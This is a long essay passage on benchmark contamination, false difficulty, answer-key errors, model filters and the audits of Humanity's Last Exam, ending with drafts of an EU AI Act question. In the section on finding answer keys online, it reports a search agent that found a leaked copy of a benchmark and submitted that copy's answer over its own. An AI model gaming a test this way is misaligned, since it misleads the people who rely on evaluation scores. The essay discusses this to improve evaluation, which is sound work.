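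Few companies publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) does this with base models, which only continue a text and have not yet learned to follow instructions. It lets them keep writing after they answer a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems of a programming test word for word, with their solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original, although none of this was in its input.

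The paper counts a question as leaked only if the model's output matches its wording, any answer options and its answer. By that rule, 34.6% of GPQA's main question set and 96% of the 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex in 2021 had leaked to ERNIE. None of the GPQA questions and 9% of the programming problems had leaked to DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When leaked questions earned no credit, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those questions without training on them. But the method also misses any question that a model was trained on and doesn't reproduce.

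Reworded copies are much harder to catch. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, they found at least one training text that posed essentially the same task in other words. Some of this duplication is unavoidable, since one of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, which many programming tutorials probably cover. But the best single filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they had found in any benchmark. *K2-Horizon* reports that at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its training data matched a benchmark, but acknowledges that the scan would not find a paraphrased or translated question.

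Evidence is mixed on how much reworded copies help a model. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained very small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Their gains vanished when the problems had new wording or new numbers, so they had only memorised the originals. Spiesberger's team trained larger models on reworded questions from a reasoning test, at a rate of about 4 in 10,000, which was the team's estimate for real training data. The models' scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other questions from the same test, though the gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests. A writer therefore shouldn't count on rewording to make a leaked question hard again.

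Writers can check whether a draft question is already online. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automates this by searching for the question together with its answer and having a model judge whether any result contains both. It flagged 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as online. Its results matched those of human checkers only 71% of the time, mostly because it missed copies that people found, so a clean result is weak evidence that a question isn't online.

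### Three tests of intrinsic knowledge

A model that has never seen a question may still know the answer. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model without search correctly answered 37% of 3,869 questions meant for testing search. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, answered 19%. The paper treats the higher score as a sign of contamination, but a model that had simply read more would also score higher.

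Closed-book benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience measure a model's intrinsic knowledge on purpose, but that knowledge is a problem when a score is supposed to measure search. *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, uses three diagnostic tests to examine whether models that search are finding answers or just confirming ones they already had.

One way to check whether models already know the answers is to test them without tools. In this setting, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4), and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lowest-scoring of the six models, answered 20.4%. These results rule out the assumption, which *DeepStress* (2026) still made two months later, that models can't answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents because the material is too recent.

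The 44.5% may overstate how much the models know. If the four attempts are independent, it is compatible with a success rate as low as 14% per attempt, and the prompt told the models to make their best guess when unsure. The test also can't distinguish intrinsic knowledge from contamination. OpenAI published BrowseComp's questions and answers in April 2025, so newer models may have trained on them.

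Even so, the closed-book score helps in reading the score with search. If T is the score with search and C the closed-book score, and if search never makes a model lose an answer it already had, then search finds

s = (T − C) / (1 − C)

of the answers the model didn't know. MiniMax scored 73.0% with search and DeepSeek V4 Pro 69.8%, so MiniMax looks like the better searcher. But s is 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek.

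Another test gives models a search engine but deletes every document that supports the right answer from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Only decoys and irrelevant pages remain. All six models did worse with this search engine than with none. The average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models could have roughly matched their closed-book scores by ignoring the search results and answering from memory.

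The paper concludes that models use search mainly to confirm their guesses and do much worse when they can't. That may be right, but two other explanations are more charitable to the models. First, someone who has a hunch, searches thoroughly and finds no support for it should doubt it. Giving up the hunch was a mistake here only because the experimenters had removed the evidence. Second, the usual search prompt told models to avoid unsupported speculation, while the closed-book prompt told them to guess. This difference can't easily explain the whole drop, because the Kimi models had their own search prompt and their scores still fell steeply, but a fair comparison would have used the same instruction in both conditions.

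The remaining test traces where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved, and this share passed 60% late in the search. When a search found supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

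The low use of evidence is more worrying than the queries that start from a guess. Proposing a candidate and then checking it is a good way to search, and a person looking for the television series would do it too. Such a query doesn't show that the model remembered the answer. Some of the unused evidence, though, may have supported clues that the model had already settled.

### Questions about the last 90 days

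As a remedy, *LiveBrowseComp* proposes asking about events too recent for the model to have learned about. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the team built the benchmark.

The facts come from six continually updated databases of dated records, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The team removed famous events, which models can pick up within days through updates, and facts that might still change, such as a film's box-office total. Filtering cut the news source from 459,000 articles to about 1,000.

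One surviving record was an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The question describes it as a collaboration between two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. A single artist directs it and plays the lead, and its theme is diaspora and the search for home. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*

The question writers first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. They then wrote questions whose answers didn't appear in the first three pages of search results. Three other people tried each question using only web search, and the team dropped the question if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. To look for other correct answers, the team ran four models eight times each on every question and had people check every different answer. Checkers also rejected a question if they found older pages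 that could replace all of its recent ones.

That last check can miss questions that a solver can answer without the recent page, even when no other page could replace it. One published example describes a software flaw from 2026, then asks what year a related flaw appeared in an email marketing tool (the answer is 2020). The description of the older flaw mentions two PHP files with nearly identical names, which might be enough to find it without identifying the 2026 one.

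In practice the questions do seem to be out of reach of memory. No model reached 2% without tools, compared with 20% to 44% on BrowseComp-Plus. With search, the average scores over four attempts were:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 29 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27 |
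| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 14 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 31 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32 |

The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 14 to 36. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats MiniMax by ten points on the new questions, as the values of s suggested it would.

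The LiveBrowseComp questions seem to be about as hard for people as the BrowseComp questions. People who had to try for at least two hours before giving up solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they attempted and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar times. On BrowseComp, models finished a cluster of questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. That cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

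This is good evidence that intrinsic knowledge had inflated the BrowseComp scores, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that knowledge explains the whole drop. Questions that are equally hard for people can differ a lot in difficulty for models. Also, if knowledge were the only cause, the models that knew the most should have lost the most. MiniMax's closed-book score on BrowseComp-Plus was nearly twice GLM 5.1's, yet MiniMax lost slightly less.

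The claim that old rankings no longer predict new ones is also weak. It rests largely on DeepSeek V3.2, which went from last to sixth. Without that model, the rank correlation between the two columns of scores is about 0.92.

### Finding the answer key online

Search can also lead a model to a copy of the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. The agents retrieved copies of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% of those in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of those in GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out an answer, saw that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer.

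To check whether these questions were just easy, the team blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 points, the full score for Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only 0.15 × 3.4, or about half a point. The true effect is probably larger, because the team checked only web addresses on one site. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the team limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, although that filter also removes legitimate sources.

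*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines medical benchmarks, many of whose questions have circulated on revision websites for years. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 97% without search and 99% with it. The model already knew nearly all the answers, so finding them online can hardly have raised its score.

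Leaked answers matter more when the model doesn't already know them. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, Tongyi Deep Research found the answer to about a quarter of the questions online. Its running answer was correct 19% of the time when it came across a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later.

The study's headline figure, that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, is less convincing. It apparently comes from comparing the score on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam with the score on the subset for which no benchmark-related links came up, and that subset may differ in difficulty. The detector found an exposed answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two percentage points of the difference.

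Restricting the search to reputable sources helps only if the questions didn't come from those sources. An agent called Valyu, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on a benchmark built from PubMed articles.

### Keeping the questions private

The obvious defence is not to publish the questions. Partial protections don't work very well. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA are both behind an access gate on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found ungated copies that other users had uploaded. Some of those users had also deleted the canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it.

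Keeping questions fully secret stops copying, but it also stops outsiders from checking them. The extent of FrontierMath's errors became known only eighteen months after the benchmark appeared, and nobody outside could have audited the private problems in the meantime. BrowseComp-Plus could identify faulty BrowseComp questions because OpenAI had published them. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. And if a laboratory both owns the private questions and sells one of the models, nobody else can verify the result.

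Publishing part of the set is a reasonable compromise. Outsiders can judge the quality of the public questions, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably seen them. FACTS Search, with 890 public and 994 private questions, is large enough for this comparison. For a model scoring 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 1.8 points, so a leak that added four points to the public score would usually be detectable. The comparison works only if the owner divided the questions at random.

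### The price of recent questions

Questions about recent events can be public from the start, but they stop being useful once models are trained on later text. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether models notice that a fact has changed, used events from February to June 2026 because the latest training cutoff reported for any of its models was January. A model trained on text from the following summer could have learned about all of them. The documentary in LiveBrowseComp is now nine months old. Scores on each new edition also can't be compared with earlier scores unless someone runs the old models on the new questions.

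Renewing a benchmark can be cheap if the questions are about major news. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) had a model write questions from clusters of news articles for about $700 per release, and they plan to renew the set every quarter. But major news is easier to guess. Without internet access, models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly. One question was which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock that drug smugglers had allegedly used. Many models inferred that it was probably the CIA, because of the agency's history of covert operations abroad. The answers are also easy to find by searching, and the best system with internet access scored 90%.

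Harder questions about recent facts cost more to write. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 800 questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. This took about 40,000 hours of GPU time, or $100 per question at an assumed $2 an hour. People checked half of the questions and found faults in 12% of those. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without them. New facts were so scarce that the team had to allow older ones as clues. The team plans to update the set only once a year, and a new generation of models could learn the answers in that time.

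Requiring recent facts also limits what a question can be about. Databases with daily timestamps contain many film releases, match results and earthquakes, but very little philosophy or organic chemistry. Some technical questions have answers that don't change, such as how many ways three units of energy can be shared among three directions. A specialist could write an expert question about last month's clinical trial or court ruling, but would have to write and check it within weeks, then repeat the work for the next edition.

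## Questions that are hard for the wrong reason

If every model gets a recent, private question wrong, the question may be excellent, or its answer key may be wrong. The scores are the same in both cases. A question has false difficulty if models fail it for some reason other than lacking the knowledge or skill it is meant to test.

### Kinds of false difficulty

The simplest wrong reason for a question to be hard is an incorrect answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on four statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam had wrong keys. One key listed three sampling methods as simple random, stratified and convenience, but the first two should have been swapped. The other questions with near-zero scores in the four exams were truly hard, depended on an image,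 or referred back to an earlier question that the models hadn't seen. The usual sign of a wrong key, as with the misprinted FrontierMath problem, is that good models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

Some questions have several valid answers. Balepur and colleagues found one in MMLU-Pro, the ten-option version of MMLU. It asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but one of the supposedly wrong options, which a language model wrote, is "does not change". A model that gets the physics right can only choose between them at random. The sign of this flaw is that strong models split between two answers, with sound working for both.

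A question can also have two valid answers because people disagree about what its words mean. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) gives the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say it doesn't, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does.

A missing assumption is harder to spot, because the writer usually doesn't notice making it. One question in Humanity's Last Exam was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and the main model accepts it with probability min(1, P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give to that word. The question asked for the probability of acceptance when the two models are identical. The answer key gave a value below 1, because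 rounding on graphics chips makes the two copies differ slightly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of the exam, changed the answer to exactly 1, since P and Q are equal, and classed the original key as wrong. The fault could equally count as a missing assumption, since each answer is right under its own assumption about rounding, and adding "ignoring rounding" to the question would have settled the answer. When an assumption is missing, solvers who disagree about the answer will agree about every step once someone tells them what to assume.

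Some questions are hard only because of trick wording, such as "How many months have 28 days?" when the answer key says twelve. A writer can detect this by rewording the question plainly. If every model finds "How many months have at least 28 days?" easy, the difficulty came entirely from the phrasing. Specialists also do no better than anyone else on such a question. Trick wording is acceptable in a test of careful reading, but in a chemistry test it adds noise to the scores.

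The last kind of difficulty comes from the required form of the answer. A sample question from Humanity's Last Exam asks about three steps in the formation of a natural compound and tells the solver to write the last as [m+n], where m and n are numbers of atoms. Without that instruction, a chemist might answer "Diels–Alder reaction", the name for a [4+2] step, and a strict marker would reject it. When format is the problem, a person who reads the rejected answers finds the right content in them.

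### How a model filter collects errors

Many recent benchmarks use a model filter, keeping only the draft questions that chosen models answer incorrectly. A question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass this filter, because a model that works out the correct answer is marked wrong.

Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts and 50 of them have wrong keys, an error rate of 5%. Models solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts, so 190 of those survive the filter. Nearly all the 50 bad ones survive too, since a model would have to make the writer's own mistake to knock one out. The benchmark now has 240 questions, of which 50, or about 21%, are wrong. In general,

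error rate after the filter = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)),

where e is the share of drafts with wrong keys and s is the share of sound drafts that the models solve. The writers can be just as careful as before, and the result still gets worse as the models improve.

| Sound drafts that models solve | Sound drafts left | Bad drafts left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
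| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

Using more models makes the filter stricter and the problem worse. If five models each solved 80% of the sound drafts and their failures were unrelated, all five would fail on fewer than one sound draft in 950. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is much smaller, but each additional model still removes sound questions and hardly any bad ones.

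A thorough review after the filter can repair the damage. In the example, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 bad questions, without rejecting any good ones, just to get back to the 5% error rate the team started with.

Humanity's Last Exam had a strict filter and a quick review. According to Phan and colleagues, each question was tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 if it had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 logged attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If each attempt had been a separate question and every flawed question had passed, a 3% error rate among the questions submitted would have become 16% among those that passed.

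Some of the attempts were probably revisions of the same question, since contributors could change a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and suggested changes such as adding more answer options. That makes sense, but rewording a question until every model fails may make it deeper or just more confusing.

Reviewers with graduate degrees checked whether the 13,000 remaining questions followed the guidelines, but they didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. This meant that nobody had to check the hardest solutions, where mistakes were easiest to miss.

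### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers knew that errors would get through. After the first release, Scale AI offered bounties for reports of major errors, paying only the first person to report each one. The organisers also recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It had noticed errors while testing its agents on them. Using human review and AI analysis, it concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its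 checks.

The organisers replied in a revision of their paper. They had audited a sample of 300 questions, removed or rewritten others with the same kinds of fault, and then audited a second sample of 300. Experts reviewed each question, and its author could answer their objections. The final rate of disagreement was 15.4%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The organisers then reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions separately and found 18% disagreement. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count against a question.

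Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the counting rule. Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer isn't enough, because in several cases one reviewer knew of something decisive that the others had missed, such as a paper from decades earlier. They have a point. One argument against a question's answer key was that nobody has found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there can be no record of the insects feeding on plants there. Someone then found an encyclopedia of insects that says people introduced snakeflies there around 1900, though they never became established. The key may still be wrong, but the argument against it was weaker than it looked. Letting question writers defend their own questions probably lowers the count, though, because they know the material best and have a reason to want their questions to survive.

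Phan and colleagues also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search can't confirm them. That is a fair objection to FutureHouse's method, though it means readers have to take those answers on trust. The remaining defence is that some multiple-choice questions in effect ask for the most plausible option. This is less convincing, because the organisers had to explain it to their reviewers, and the models would have needed the same explanation.

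Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba made the largest correction in February 2026, when they reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team treated extreme disagreement between the models and the answer key as a warning. For questions that looked repairable, two teams proposed corrections independently and a third group of experts chose the final version. In the end, 668 questions needed no change, 1,143 were revised and 689 were left as uncertain.

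The 73% includes questions that may not have been wrong. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking. The uncertain questions include many in physics, engineering and the humanities that the reviewers didn't have the expertise to settle. The problem with a faulty answer was usually that it was incorrect. In computer science, nearly all the faults in the questions' wording were errors of notation.

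Seven models took the text-only questions in both versions. The last two columns cover the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
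| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall, which implies that about 26% of the questions were changed. The gains for most of the other models imply almost the same share. This is well above the organisers' 15.4%, partly because it includes small repairs to notation.

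By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52.5% on the repaired ones. The repaired questions were easier than the rest for every model in the table, though only by about a point for Gemini. Filtering out questions that models answer correctly would produce this pattern, because it removes easy questions with correct keys but keeps easy questions with wrong keys.

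The repair process may also have inflated the scores on repaired questions. It used models' earlier answers and suggested corrections as evidence, so some of the new answer keys may favour the answers models tend to give, even though experts made the final decision. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but Qwen gained no more from the corrections than the other models did.

The errors lowered every model's score but hardly affected the ranking. The only change was that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, which had tied on the original exam, were half a point apart without the errors.

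Zhai and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. Fixing a question's wording raised their average confidence by 2 to 11 points, so unusually low confidence may help identify badly worded questions. The signal is weak, and a model is likely to be unsure about hard questions too.

Humanity's Last Exam now has several versions, so anyone who quotes a score has to say which one they mean. The versions include the original, HLE-Verified, FutureHouse's subset and HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question set that Artificial Analysis uses. The organisers have also promised a regularly updated edition called HLE-Rolling.

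### How errors cap a score

GPQA's lead author has argued that people are wrong to dismiss a whole benchmark over a bad question, and that errors mostly make scores less informative near the top of the range. On the full set of GPQA questions, specialists agreed with the answer key 74% of the time, after allowing for mistakes they had admitted. The other 26% may be faulty, so it is sensible to treat a higher score as a sign that a model is better at science only up to 74%. This assumes that models learn to answer the sound questions first.

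The ceiling for GPQA Diamond should be much higher, because the team chose questions on which specialists agreed with the answer key. It may still be below 100%, since a specialist can choose the right option for the wrong reason.

If r is the share of faulty questions and m is the share of those on which a strong solver matches the key anyway, the ceiling is

1 − r + rm.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' 15.4% error rate gives a ceiling of about 85% if m is zero. If a quarter of the questions are faulty and a strong model matches the answer key on a fifth of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the changed questions, the ceiling is 80%. The best score given earlier, 61.4%, is roughly 20 points below these ceilings. Errors also shrink the gaps between models that score below the ceiling. If 20% of questions are unanswerable, two models 10 points apart on the sound questions will be only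 8 points apart on the whole test.

Models can score above the ceiling because some mistakes are predictable. One GPQA question asks about the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators are matrices that describe how a process, such as noise, changes a state, so a state has none of its own. One specialist pointed this out. Another admitted to a careless mistake in answering, agreed with the writer's key, and said a solver could have found the right option by elimination. One of the coefficients was also wrong, but a physicist who read the question after its release could still use the general rules for such operators to tell that the keyed option was right.

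A model that scores above the ceiling has therefore become better at working out what question writers meant, mistakes included. That skill is useful, since users make mistakes too, but it isn't knowledge of physics. Bowman and Dahl describe a similar effect in older language tests, where a model could learn from thousands of labelled examples which label people usually choose in ambiguous cases, and so outscore any individual person. On GPQA Diamond the best models now score above 95%. Either fewer than one question in twenty is unanswerable or the models have learned some of the writers' habits, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

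### BenchMarker

Checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, so Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to look for faults in multiple-choice questions automatically. It searches online for copies of each question and checks for shortcuts and bad writing.

To find shortcuts, BenchMarker shows three models the answer options without the question. Each model picks an option and guesses the question. Suppose the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or because it is the only item people normally recycle, so the question is probably about recycling. BenchMarker counts a shortcut only if the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, models chose the right option without the question 83% of the time, but only 6% of the questions counted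 as having shortcuts. Tests that measure only a model's accuracy without the question, like the one described earlier for MMLU, may therefore exaggerate the problem.

BenchMarker checks questions for writing faults using 19 rules that teachers have used for more than twenty years. For example, a question should have one right answer and plausible wrong ones, the options should fit the question grammatically, and numerical options should be in order. A language model judges each rule separately.

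Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. In education, a question that breaks two or more of the rules is unacceptable. By that standard, BenchMarker flagged 25% of the questions from the SAT (the US college entrance exam), 64% of those from MMLU and 100% of those from HellaSwag, where a model wrote the wrong options. Questions from student exams had far fewer writing faults than those written by paid online workers or models.

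These percentages need some caution. The best single judge agreed with human labels on 82% of decisions about writing faults, but a judge that never found any fault would have agreed on 74%. With 19 rules, if each check wrongly flagged 5% of good questions, independently of the others, about a quarter of good questions would appear to break at least two rules. False alarms could therefore account for most of the SAT's 25%, but not most of HellaSwag's 100%. A question can also break a style rule, such as putting numbers in order, and still be a fair test.

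Models correctly answered 75% of the questions with two or more writing faults, compared with 83% of the others. The faulty questions may have been harder for other reasons, so the faults may not account for the whole gap. Removing these questions also changed the ranking of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Random samples of the same size changed the ranking less. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall judge of writing faults, and BenchMarker uses the best judge for each rule. If Gemini tends to label questions unclear when it can't answer them, removing those questions would inflate its ranking.

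MMLU-Pro's developers tried to make MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, and the ten models' average score is 63% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 79% on MMLU. But BenchMarker found that some options marked wrong are actually right, as in the question about atomic numbers. The share of questions with this flaw rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, so part of the drop in scores is probably false difficulty.

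Asking a model to fix the faults doesn't work very well yet. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite the TruthfulQA questions, giving them a list of the faults in each. The share of questions with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, and more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

### Is it fair to filter against particular models?

A model filter is attractive because it keeps a test hard. As long as the best models make mistakes, the filter will keep producing questions that they fail. Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to fool a chosen model, is based on this idea.

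Bowman and Dahl object that collecting questions which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of a team's draft questions correctly, but their mistakes are unrelated. The team keeps only the 40% that A got wrong. A now scores zero, apart from lucky second attempts, while B still scores 60%. A company could therefore top the ranking with a model that makes as many mistakes as A, as long as they are different mistakes.

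The filter also removes questions on whatever the chosen model already does well. A filtered arithmetic test might contain no addition, so a new model that was worse at addition would lose no marks for it. The score is then a poor measure of overall arithmetic ability.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects with 18 models and four language benchmarks. For each model used as a filter, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few questions were left to remove, then tested all 18 models on the remainder.

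Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. In MNLI, one of the benchmarks, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking depended heavily on which model was used as the filter, and models with the same base as the filter did especially badly. The filter also selected too many questions on which the human labellers had disagreed, just as filtering concentrated the doubtful questions in the example of the 1,000 drafts.

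Chance alone would produce some of the reshuffling. If every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking. On the two benchmarks where scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher. All 18 models are also tiny by today's standards. But Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness in two benchmarks whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model, a method closer to how teams filter today.

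Humanity's Last Exam offers a rough check with later models. These are the scores that Phan and colleagues give for the cleaned-up exam.

| Model | Part of the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | No | 8.5% |
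| o3-mini (text only) | No | 13.4% |

Models that weren't used to filter the questions also did badly, so the questions weren't hard only for the filter models. But the table doesn't reliably show whether o3-mini was better than o1. The organisers removed nearly every question that o1 answered correctly during filtering, so its 8% comes largely from questions it failed once and later got right. They didn't remove questions because o3-mini answered them correctly. A fair ranking would leave out the filter models or mark their scores as not comparable.

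Bowman and Dahl prefer large tests with accurate labels and no filter. By their figures, detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand questions, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Few teams could pay specialists to write several hundred thousand questions, which is why filters are still common.

One compromise is a milder filter. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions from a workshop, accepted a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Sound questions that two or three models could solve could therefore survive, which keeps down the share of bad ones. Contributors also had to write full solutions, and several found mistakes by doing so. After the evaluation, the original authors rechecked every question that no model had solved, since these were the most likely to have wrong answer keys.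 However, many contributors had revised their questions after reading the models' answers, even when the questions had already passed. Some of those changes will have removed mistakes, but others may have made the questions harder for those five models in particular.

The unfairness to particular models matters less over time. Hardly anyone now needs to know how GPT-4o compares with Grok 2, and none of today's leading models was used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam. But the wrong answer keys that the filter let through stay in the exam until someone finds and corrects them.

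## Writing and testing a question from first draft to acceptance

A first draft is usually too easy, and making it harder tends to introduce mistakes. The example in this section is a question about the European Union's AI Act. Answering the first version takes one search, while answering the fourth requires an obscure rule and a calculation.

### Four drafts of one question

Draft 1: On what date did the EU AI Act enter into force?

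The answer is 1 August 2024. A search brings up news stories that give the date, such as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and a recent model can probably answer without searching. The wording is sound, though. "When did the AI Act take effect?" would have several right answers, because different parts of the law apply from different dates.

Draft 2: Does a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, exceed the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk?

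The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when training adjusts it. For the model in Draft 2, C is 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the answer is yes.

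The model in the question is invented, so no page describes it. But a language model may well remember the threshold and the formula, and guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. The numbers are also close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, so an article about that model may contain nearly the same calculation.

Draft 2 also leaves out an assumption. The formula counts only the parameters used for each token, which in many recent models are a minority of the total. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main training stage, figures almost identical to those in Draft 2. But it uses only about 23.6 billion parameters for each token. Counting all the parameters gives 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 2.1 × 10²⁴, well under it. The question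 therefore has to say that the model is "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter for every token.

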